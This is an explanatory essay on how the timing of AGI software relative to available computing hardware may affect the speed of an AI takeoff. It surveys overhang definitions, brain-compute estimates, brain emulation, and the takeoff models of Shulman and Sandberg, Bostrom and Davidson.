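# AGI Software, Available Hardware and the Speed of AI Takeoff

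## What takeoff, computing power and overhang mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would last, and part of the disagreement is about how much computer hardware will exist when the decisive software arrives.

Suppose a team writes software that can do almost any mental work a person can do, but needs a whole supercomputer to run at human speed. If the team finishes when only one such machine exists, and the program barely fits on it, the world gains one very expensive worker, and adding a second requires building another supercomputer. If the team finishes the same program twenty years later, when data centres hold thousands of equally powerful machines, the world could gain thousands of workers within days, because software can be copied like any other file. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg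 argued in 2010 that the later date would probably make what follows more sudden. People have argued about this since, often while using the same words for different things.

### The basic terms

The imaginary program is an AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI software that can do most cognitive work that people can do. There is no agreed threshold. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. They say their definition is of human-level AI and excludes the specialised know-how that employers pay for. Tom Davidson sets a higher bar in a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His AGI could "readily" perform practically all cognitive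 tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that organisations could adapt their work to it within a year and would profit from doing so. A system with a good general education but without the specialised knowledge to do a tax lawyer's job could be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but not under Davidson's.

Davidson also distinguishes between performing a task, which requires only the skill, and automating it, which also requires enough computers to run a copy of the AI in place of each person who does the task now. The program on the lone supercomputer can perform nearly all cognitive work, but it automates only about one person's share.

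In AI, "compute" means both computing hardware and the calculations it performs. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers, according to the *Estimation* notes on how the research group Epoch AI fills its database of AI models. Training compute is the compute used to build a model. Epoch AI estimates it at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, about twelve times as much. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model, for instance to answer one question or to keep one copy working for a day.

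Training a model can take far more computing power than running it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay about restrictions on training, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that the result could run on about eight. The gap may widen as models grow because, according to the same reader, tripling a model's size multiplies the computation needed to train it by nine and the computation needed to run it by only three.

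Neither kind of compute reflects how well a program uses the hardware, so forecasters also use the term effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 software.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones.

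A weak version of this loop is already common. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast, an unnoticeable gain. If Google's products did most of the staff's thinking for them, a 10% gain in the products might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the loop would start to matter. Bostrom calls the point where a system's own work becomes the main driver of its further improvement the "crossover".

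### Software first or hardware first

The two years in the supercomputer example represent the two orders in which the software for powerful AI and cheap hardware to run it could arrive. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the standard account of both. There is a hardware overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. In that case, there will probably be a great many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, people build the first powerful AI at great expense and it stays rare for a while.

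People also name the two cases after the last missing ingredient. AGI is hardware-limited if a team has the software but not enough chips to run it, and software-limited if enough chips exist, probably in use for other work, but nobody has found the right algorithms.

The word "probably" matters in the AI Impacts account, which assumes that owners will turn their hardware over to the new software. A chip busy with weather forecasts or video games counts only if its owner will sell or lend the time. The definition also gives no number for "many". A convenient way to add one is to use headroom, the compute available when the software arrives divided by the compute that one human-level system needs. In the supercomputer example, headroom is 1 in the early year and several thousand in the late one. Real cases could fall anywhere between, and whether to call a headroom of 30 an overhang would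 be a matter of taste.

Software is "late" if it arrives after the hardware needed to run it, whatever the year. AGI could arrive as early as 2028 and still have more than enough hardware available. It could also arrive in 2060 with too little, if the only program anyone had managed to write needed an enormous amount of computing power.

### Three things people call an overhang

AI Impacts defines "overhang" clearly enough, but many people use the word to mean something else. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that writers avoid the term or define it every time. The poster had asked some friends what it meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a concept the poster considers useless. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train a human-level system, so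 the claim is empty unless it specifies how good the methods are. A commenter replied that we can still sensibly ask how likely it is that we are one or two easily found insights away from AGI on a modest budget. That seems right, though the question is more about undiscovered algorithms than about chips.

Most of the uses in circulation come down to three, and it helps to give each a plainer name.

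**Divertible hardware** is what AI Impacts means by overhang. It consists of machines that already exist when AGI arrives and could run it, whether they are idle or doing less valuable work. The amount of this hardware affects how many copies of the AGI could run soon afterwards.

**Room to scale up training** is what *Cruxes for overhang* means by "overhang". An overhang exists to the extent that leading AI companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, chiefly through bigger training runs. It is naturally measured in orders of magnitude. If a law caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP while chips keep getting cheaper, and a company can afford 10²⁸ FLOP on the day the law is repealed, the overhang was two orders of magnitude. People debating whether to pause AI development usually have this meaning in mind, and this kind of overhang can build up even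 when AGI is far off. *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests this meaning as the best candidate if the field must have one official definition. One commenter objected that it has little to do with hard and soft takeoff, the context in which Bostrom had used "hardware overhang".

LessWrong's reference entry *Computing Overhang* uses the term for a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by a council of science advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, a benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The 2003 algorithm would therefore have made the problem 43,000 times faster to solve on 1988 computers.

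Such a discovery could come before AGI and might let a company build it with a much smaller training run than the largest it could afford. It could also come after AGI, if the first system runs on inefficient algorithms and can help improve them. Commenters on *Taboo “compute overhang”* call these pre-AGI and post-AGI overhangs.

Divertible hardware is the numerator of the headroom fraction, and replacing wasteful algorithms reduces the denominator. The fraction doesn't include room to scale up training.

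Confusing these meanings of overhang can reverse a conclusion. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the world has a million AI chips, and a company uses 900,000 of them in one training run that produces an AGI needing 100 chips per copy. Just before the run starts, someone asks an analyst whether there is an overhang. The analyst is thinking of room to scale up training and says no, because using every chip on Earth would add only 11%. The person who asked has read AI Impacts and takes this to mean that AGI will be rare at first. But when training ends, the 900,000 chips are free to run 9,000 copies, so the overhang was very large by the definition that person had in mind.

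The same mistake leads to bad advice. Someone who wants to prevent an overhang might urge companies to keep their training runs as large as the chip supply allows. This would use up the room to scale, but all one million existing chips would still be available to run copies afterwards. If someone later found an algorithm that needed 10 chips per copy instead of 100, those chips could run 100,000 copies instead of 10,000.

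### Where the clock starts and stops

Authors also define "takeoff" differently. For most purposes, it is enough to divide takeoffs roughly into "fast" ones, which take months or less, and "slow" ones, which take years or decades. But authors choose different start and end points for measuring that time. Matthew Barnett collected more than a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) after noticing that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something other than he had assumed.

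Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence vastly greater than that of present humanity put together. He calls takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

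The same history can be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's, so two people could agree on every event and still disagree about what to call it. For example, suppose AI systems still below human level push economic growth to 19% a year, which doubles output in four years, and the first human-level system then appears and becomes strongly superintelligent in a week.

Davidson measures a different period, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%, which is about where Bostrom's period starts. He admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but one success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. His median estimate is three years. When he counts only tasks in software and hardware research, it rises to five,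 apparently because he thinks research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would reach the first 20% sooner and the period would be longer. His best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence is less than a year, so his estimate of how long takeoff lasts depends on which of these three periods is meant.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from the arrival of an Automated Coder, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AGI project. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, can replace the project's human researchers as well. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is surely a lower bar than outthinking all of humanity combined. In December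 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 60% chance that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than three years, and a 30% chance that it would take less than one. The same forecast gives a shorter takeoff if measured from the Superhuman AI Researcher, because it then excludes the months or years spent automating research judgement.

Lifland's 60% for three years and Davidson's median of three years are similar figures for different periods. Davidson's period ends at AGI, while Lifland's continues to superintelligence, so one estimate could be right and the other badly wrong.

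The measured length of a takeoff depends on how AGI is defined, because the definition determines when takeoff starts. Ajeya Cotra observes in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version of it in mind. Counting from this milder AGI, which arrives earlier, exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect. She would rather measure takeoff by progress in physical technology once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in one calendar year. On the "fast" view she describes, AI could improve itself for months inside data centres while this measure hardly changed, and then centuries' worth of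 technology would arrive within months, weeks or days.

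## Why late AGI software may bring a faster takeoff

The claim that late software makes for a sudden takeoff began as a reply to people who were forecasting AGI from the price of computers. Shulman and Sandberg called those forecasters' reasoning the "hardware argument". Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk the two had just given, breaks it into three premises:

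1. Moore's law, the long-running exponential fall in the price of computing, will produce cheap processors as powerful as a human brain by, say, 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, somebody will use them to build human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

If all three hold, the explosion comes by 2070. The post names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the technology writer James Martin as having argued this way. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) gives a version in which the software follows cheap hardware within two decades, which puts human-level AI before 2060. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used similar considerations to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

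Critics usually attacked premise 2, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were already fast enough. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), McCarthy joked that the field lacked only as much theory as two Newtons and three Einsteins could produce.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. A computer doing one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line in a video image, and one doing 100 MIPS could follow a road. He argued that AI had seemed to stall because researchers hadn't been using the improved computers. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines running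 AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS because funding shrank and laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each AI program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text and drive across the country.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and vision, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed limited progress there. These researchers had chosen problems where the difficulty was how much knowledge a program had, and Moravec's evidence did not show that faster chips would help with those problems. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

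Moravec worked through the suggestion with a toy model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Their computers are powerful enough in year 20. If the funder fires seven-eighths of the researchers and gives the rest computers eight times as powerful, the date moves up to year 17. With only ten researchers it moves up to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson noticed that the model also had an odd implication. If a bigger workforce had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

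### Shulman and Sandberg's reply

Hanson's plan fails if research takes time that extra people can't replace. Shulman and Sandberg built their reply on this point twelve years later.

They found premise 1 fairly plausible and premise 3 moderately so. To assess premise 2, they looked at whether better hardware had improved AI. It had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets. But in many areas the link was weak, and better software often produced bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable increase in machine intelligence.

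Their explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that people must take one after another. The necessary insights are rare. Experiments take time to design and run, and researchers need the results of one before they can plan the next. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten years. On this view, progress is slow and intermittent, and cheap processors do little to speed it up.

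Chess shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Moravec reports that the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, and he gives much of the credit to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, plotted ratings from the 1980s onwards and noted that they rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially. The two observations are compatible. Moravec's figures imply a gain of about 80 rating points per doubling of search, if hardware gets all the credit. That is a weak return on exponential growth if the measure is rating, but the growth in hardware was still enough to beat the world champion.

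The billionfold comparison is weaker still, because (if Moravec is right) AI programs saw little of that growth before 1990. It also predates most of the success of large neural networks. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists the availability of computing power as a key contributor to recent progress in AI. This part of the 2010 case is therefore less convincing now, but the conclusion about takeoff requires only that the software might arrive years after the hardware, for whatever reason.

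That conclusion applies the contrast between the lone supercomputer and the full data centres to an intelligence explosion. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, and the explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the last requirement, hardware growth doesn't limit the explosion at the start, and the spare hardware can run faster or bigger AIs as well as more copies.

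An optimist about software should therefore expect an early takeoff that starts at the pace of Moore's law, and a pessimist should expect a late, very sharp one. Sandberg added that it looked "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". He worried more about a sharp takeoff because it would follow a long run of disappointing results, so most societies would be unprepared. There would also be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to skimp on safety.

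### Setting the hardware date

Whether AGI software is late depends on when hardware became good enough to run it. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so forecasters estimate how many calculations it performs per second and when that much computing becomes affordable.

Moravec started from the retina, which does a job similar to one that robot vision programs already did. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In the same set of commentaries, Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical. His rough count of the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex came to 10¹⁶.

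Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second a plausible range for the computing power needed to match the human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He warned that it is easier to show that some amount is sufficient than that it is required, since the brain may not have evolved to use the least computation possible.

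Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, consider such figures far too low. They start with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and make two corrections. First, the lower estimates count a calculation only when a neuron fires, about once a second, but a neuron is constantly "deciding" whether to fire and can do so about 100 times a second, so they multiply the total by 100. Second, they cite an experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one cortical neuron, so they multiply the total by another 1,000, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹.

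The second correction is open to question, because reproducing everything a neuron does may take far more computation than reproducing only what matters for thinking. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves treat the brain only as a starting point, and give an 80% chance that AGI will need computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

The table converts these estimates into money and time, using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' optimistic figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, rented at $2.50 an hour) and counting one instruction as one FLOP. The last column assumes that the amount of affordable computing doubles every two years.

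| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost per hour of one "brain" | Hardware date, relative to Moravec's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $0.25 | – |
| Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | 7 years later |
| Sandberg's 1998 comment | 10¹⁶ | $25 | 13 years later |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | $250,000 | 40 years later |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | $2.5 million | 47 years later |

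If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the hardware date has already passed, and any AGI that arrives now is late. But AGI software no more efficient than a brain would be decades early if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right.

The date also depends on how fast prices fall. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, priced several estimates of the brain's computing power at between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour. She assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every four years. At that rate, hardware matching an estimate of 10²² operations per second, which then cost $1 billion an hour, would compete with a person paid $100 an hour in 28 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the improvement in AI chips at about 27% a year. A tenfold gain would then take nearly ten years, and Grace's 28 years would become about 67.

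People also disagree about what counts as affordable. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on a $1,000 machine. Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time its hardware cost $1 million, which brings the date forward by more than a decade. Changes in these assumptions can offset one another. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He still forecast that a personal computer would reach that power around 2030, close to the date he had given in the 1980s for a lower target and a more expensive machine, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he expected.

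### How quickly the gap grows

Once there is a hardware date, a simple formula shows what a delay does. Suppose affordable compute doubles every *d* years, and the software arrives *T* years after one human-level system becomes affordable. Then

headroom = 2^(*T*/*d*)

With *d* = 2, if the software is ten years late, five doublings have passed and headroom is 32. If it is twenty years late, headroom is about 1,000. If it is four years early, *T* is −4 and headroom is one quarter, so the developers can either run a single copy at a quarter of human speed or find four times as much money.

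The following figures are an illustration, and the doubling times are not forecasts.

| | *d* = 3 years | *d* = 2 years | *d* = 1 year | *d* = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 4 years early | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 5 years late | 3 | 6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 10 years late | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 20 years late | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Time for headroom to go from 1 to 10 | 10 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

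Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that the AI hardware performance a dollar buys doubles about every three years. Moravec thought the doubling time for computers had shrunk from 24 months after the Second World War to 12 months by the late 1990s. Affordable compute can grow faster than either of these rates if budgets are also rising.

As the bottom row shows, headroom stays between 1 and 10 for 6.6 years if compute doubles every two years, and for only 1.7 years if it doubles every six months. Estimates of the hardware date differ by decades, so the software is unlikely to arrive in that window unless something links the two dates. More likely, the first system will be barely affordable, or there will be enough hardware to run a great many copies.

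Machine learning ties AGI software to available hardware to some extent, because developers make the software by using compute to train it. However skilled they are, they can't train a system until they can afford the training run.

The economist James Miller described the early case in a 2008 debate with Hanson and others. He imagined a group with $300 million that builds the first digital copy of a human mind. The group would rent other people's machines at off-peak hours instead of buying a computer, and if it needed only a thousand hours, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware for that time. Even so, he thought the copy might take ten seconds to do a second's worth of human thinking. That is a headroom of one tenth, which means the software would be 6.6 years early with a two-year doubling time. In the years before such minds became cheap, everyone would know they were coming,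 and governments might pour trillions into getting them first.

Large headroom figures are easy to overinterpret. With a headroom of 1,000, a project that could once have run only one AI worker could run a thousand, about the staff of a good-sized research institute. That would be extraordinary, but not obviously explosive. Much depends on whether the thousand work at human speed and whether the project can also get everyone else's computers.

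### Fast minds instead of many

Spare hardware can also be used to run AIs faster. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, by the time somebody writes it there may be enough hardware to run AIs that think far faster than people do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff would be abrupt, had made a more striking version of the point in 2008. A processor of the time performed about two billion sequential steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once largely to make up for how slow each one is, and that a mid-sized computer cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. He thought hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that people owned very fast machines they didn't know how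 to use for thinking, so getting the theory right could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

This version doesn't require a hardware date based on the brain's total operations, but it does depend on Yudkowsky's suspicion about neurons, and some of his readers thought he had the neuroscience wrong. If thinking involves an enormous amount of parallel arithmetic, a fast clock is much less of an advantage.

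Speed also matters to Shulman and Sandberg's argument because they held that adding researchers doesn't get around a serial bottleneck. A thousand copies of an AI working at human speed might therefore face the same difficulty as a thousand people. One AI thinking a thousand times as fast could get through a series of ideas that each depend on the last more quickly, though it would still have to wait for its experiments.

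### Brain emulation

The same argument applies to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working simulation of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online essay, divides what an emulation needs besides hardware into two largely independent problems, either of which could be the last to be solved. One is scanning a particular brain to record how its neurons connect and how strong the connections are. The other is learning the rules by which neurons compute, without which even a perfect scan is useless.

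Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how often hardware, neuroscience or scanning would be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. He simulated 100,000 futures, choosing at random the level of detail that an emulation needs, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the course of computer prices, and the dates at which scanning and neuroscience succeed. Hardware came last in 56% of these futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

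Sandberg then calculated how many emulations $1 million could pay to run on the day the first one arrived. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the number was between 0.001 and 1, because the project was spending its whole budget on one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the most common results were below 1,000, but some ran into the billions. In the most extreme cases, the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came after computing had been getting cheaper for decades. He wasn't sure how seriously to take these cases.

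The amount of warning also depends on whether hardware or neuroscience is the last requirement for human brain emulation. If it is hardware, scientists will have been running emulations of small animals for years, and everyone will be able to see that emulating a human only requires greater scale. A breakthrough in neuroscience, however, could come after the field had seemed stuck for a long time.

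Sandberg says most of the inputs are his own guesses, and the split between the three cases is sensitive to them. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of futures and hardware in only 32%. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson mainly objected that the model has the cost of computing reach a permanent minimum within a few decades. Sandberg later conceded that such a minimum isn't certain and added a variant without one.

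*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), based on more than a year of interviews and reading, concludes that the main barrier to better brain models is neither hardware nor algorithms. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that AI will take over the laborious reconstruction of wiring diagrams from images, which would leave physical scanning as the main constraint. If scanning remains the constraint, the number of emulations that could run once it succeeds will grow each year as computing gets cheaper.

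In 2010 Sandberg considered emulation as a way to avoid a late and sharp AI takeoff. People can speed up emulation by working harder on scanning and neuroscience, and if it arrived while hardware was still scarce, the transition would be gradual. But he also recognized that a project that gets stuck on the neuroscience ends up with the same overhang it was meant to avoid.

### Could a late takeoff be gradual?

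Shulman and Sandberg's claim has to be about software that is late relative to the hardware, because AGI can arrive at a late date without its software being late in that sense. In Sandberg's simulation, brain emulation tended to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience was the last requirement to be met than when hardware was. That is partly a result of his assumption that serious scanning research begins within 30 years. Someone who accepts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures for the brain, and expects AGI in 2075 on the most computing power people can then afford, has a coherent case for a late and smooth takeoff.

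Even in that form, the claim is too strong. If rare insights and slow experiments delayed human researchers for decades, they might also delay AI researchers. Anyone who expects faster progress has to explain why ten thousand copies of an AI would overcome a bottleneck that ten thousand people could not. High thinking speed is a partial answer, and an AI might be better at having insights, but neither follows from having plenty of chips.

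Sandberg himself has listed other possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself, including economic growth, investment, the complexity of software and the need to gather evidence by interacting with the world. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel quote the list in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* and argue that an explosion is likely anyway. Someone who expects one of these limits to slow AI down can still consistently believe in a late, gradual takeoff. Shulman and Sandberg established the narrower point that when software comes long after sufficient hardware, a shortage of hardware can't be what makes the takeoff gradual at the start.

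### What the argument takes for granted

The formula treats the hardware requirement as fixed, but the first AGI might use compute inefficiently. If it needed 100 times as much compute as the estimate used to set the hardware date, software that was twenty years late would have a headroom of about 10 instead of 1,000 (with *d* = 2). Better algorithms would lower the requirement, and might do so quickly after the first success.

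The argument also depends on someone being able to divert existing hardware to AGI. During the 2008 debate, Shulman imagined the first team to emulate a brain buying up much of the world's hardware, or a government converting its server farms to run copies. Hanson expected a slower process, in which rival teams learn one another's secrets, work out how to sell the product and wait for customers to reorganise their work around it. Part of this disagreement is about who would own the copies, which has little effect on how many there could be. The time customers need does affect the number. So does secrecy, which Shulman acknowledged the buyer would need because a government that understood what the machines were for might seize them.

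Finally, *T* is the number of years until AGI arrives, which assumes that it arrives complete at a single moment and that the spare computers run nothing comparable before then. If AI instead becomes general gradually, there is no such moment, and weaker systems may already be using much of the hardware that was assumed to be available to the first full AGI.

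## Whether the first general systems would be weaker than people

If AI becomes general gradually, the first general systems may still be weaker than people, and scarce hardware is one possible reason. It could make them slower, less capable or few in number. Suppose a model needs 10¹⁵ operations per second to work at human speed. If its developers have only 10¹⁴, they can run it at a tenth of human speed, so that a day's work takes ten days, or they can build a smaller model that works at human speed but can't do everything that people can. If they have 10¹⁵, they can run the full model at human speed, but only one copy of it.

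Speed and number come out of the same budget:

copies × speed × operations per second that one copy needs at human speed = available compute

With 10¹⁷ operations per second, the developers could run 100 copies at human speed, or 10 copies at ten times human speed. Extra hardware, once installed, therefore fixes a shortage of copies or of speed. Adding copies is easier than speeding one up, because chips that share the work of a single copy must keep exchanging results, while separate copies can run mostly independently. But companies do sell extra speed without more copies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that customers can make Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times as fast by paying double.

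If a model is too small, though, ten times the hardware only lets its owners run ten copies of it, and ten copies that can't follow a proof are no substitute for one model that can. To get a more capable model, they have to train a bigger one. That can take months, and a model ten times as big may need a hundred times as much training compute.

Giving a model more time to think, or letting it try many times and keeping the best answer, can partly substitute for retraining. In the summary of his takeoff report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, where generating 100 solutions and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. He suggests that a training run ten times too small for AGI might still be enough if the resulting model got 100 times the thinking time. So extra hardware can immediately make up for some lack of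 ability, at least where somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

With today's methods, a hardware shortage is more likely to make a system less able than to make it slow or limit the number of copies, because the chips that trained a model can usually run many copies of it. In Davidson's simulations, a lack of chips to run AI rarely delayed automation. But according to his full *Takeoff speeds report*, if AGI needs little training, it could arrive before the world has enough chips to run it in place of everyone whose work it can do.

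### Spare hardware and unread text

Bostrom thought that a system near human level might not stay there for long. His reasoning, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so any forecast has to come from assumptions about the two terms.

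Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it offsets the rise in optimization power, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom saw several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around human level. A project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A machine that understood text as well as a person, but read much faster, could absorb a large part of what civilisation has written. Researchers might also find one last key insight after everything else was in place. He concluded that takeoff would probably take years at most, though he didn't rule out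 decades.

In 2014 a member of the reading group asked why the internet's content and additional chips would still be unused. A machine that can read very fast would surely have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. If chips were cheap and useful, developers would already have bought many of them to strengthen its weaker predecessors. Both resources look enormous only if one imagines AI appearing fully formed at human level. Both are also one-off gains, according to another comment, so they can't sustain an intelligence explosion.

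The best reply in the discussion was that the ability to use these resources might come in a jump. Perhaps systems below some threshold can't read at all, or the right algorithm does nothing useful until it fully works. But the person who suggested this acknowledged that the prediction of a fast takeoff would then depend on the jump, and anyone making that prediction would have to say why to expect one. Somebody else objected that key insights this large rarely come late, and that one could make the same argument about any project.

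The objection has held up well for text. Developers trained language models to predict enormous quantities of writing when the models were still far weaker than people at most things, so systems did not have to reach human level before they could learn from that writing. The case is less clear for hardware, because developers can use up spare chips only if they have a method that benefits from them.

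### Davidson's 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's 2023 model assumes that AI improves continuously as the effective compute in the largest training run grows, with no role for key insights. The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and on how fast developers can supply it.

His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. The evidence in Open Philanthropy's summary points in several directions:

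- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a factor of about 100 might be enough.
- OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that closing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of roughly 100,000.
- If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from short exercises but needs month-long ones for the rest, the factor is larger still.
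- Partly automating a job is awkward, because its tasks depend on one another. An AI that could take over a fifth of a job without much reorganisation might be close to doing all of it, which would make the gap smaller.

He then calculated effective compute by multiplying dollars spent on the largest training run, operations per dollar, and the efficiency of the software. With people doing all the research, he expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year, which would cross the gap in eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave twelve years. When he let AI take over part of the research as it improved, the time fell to five years. Across 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the median was 2.9 years.

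Davidson also worked out what would happen if AGI needed less compute. The table compares a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP using 2020 algorithms with his usual assumption of 10³⁶. The probabilities are his judgements, from his essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and the last two rows come from the simulations.

| | AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP |
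|---|---|---|
| Chance that takeoff lasts under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |
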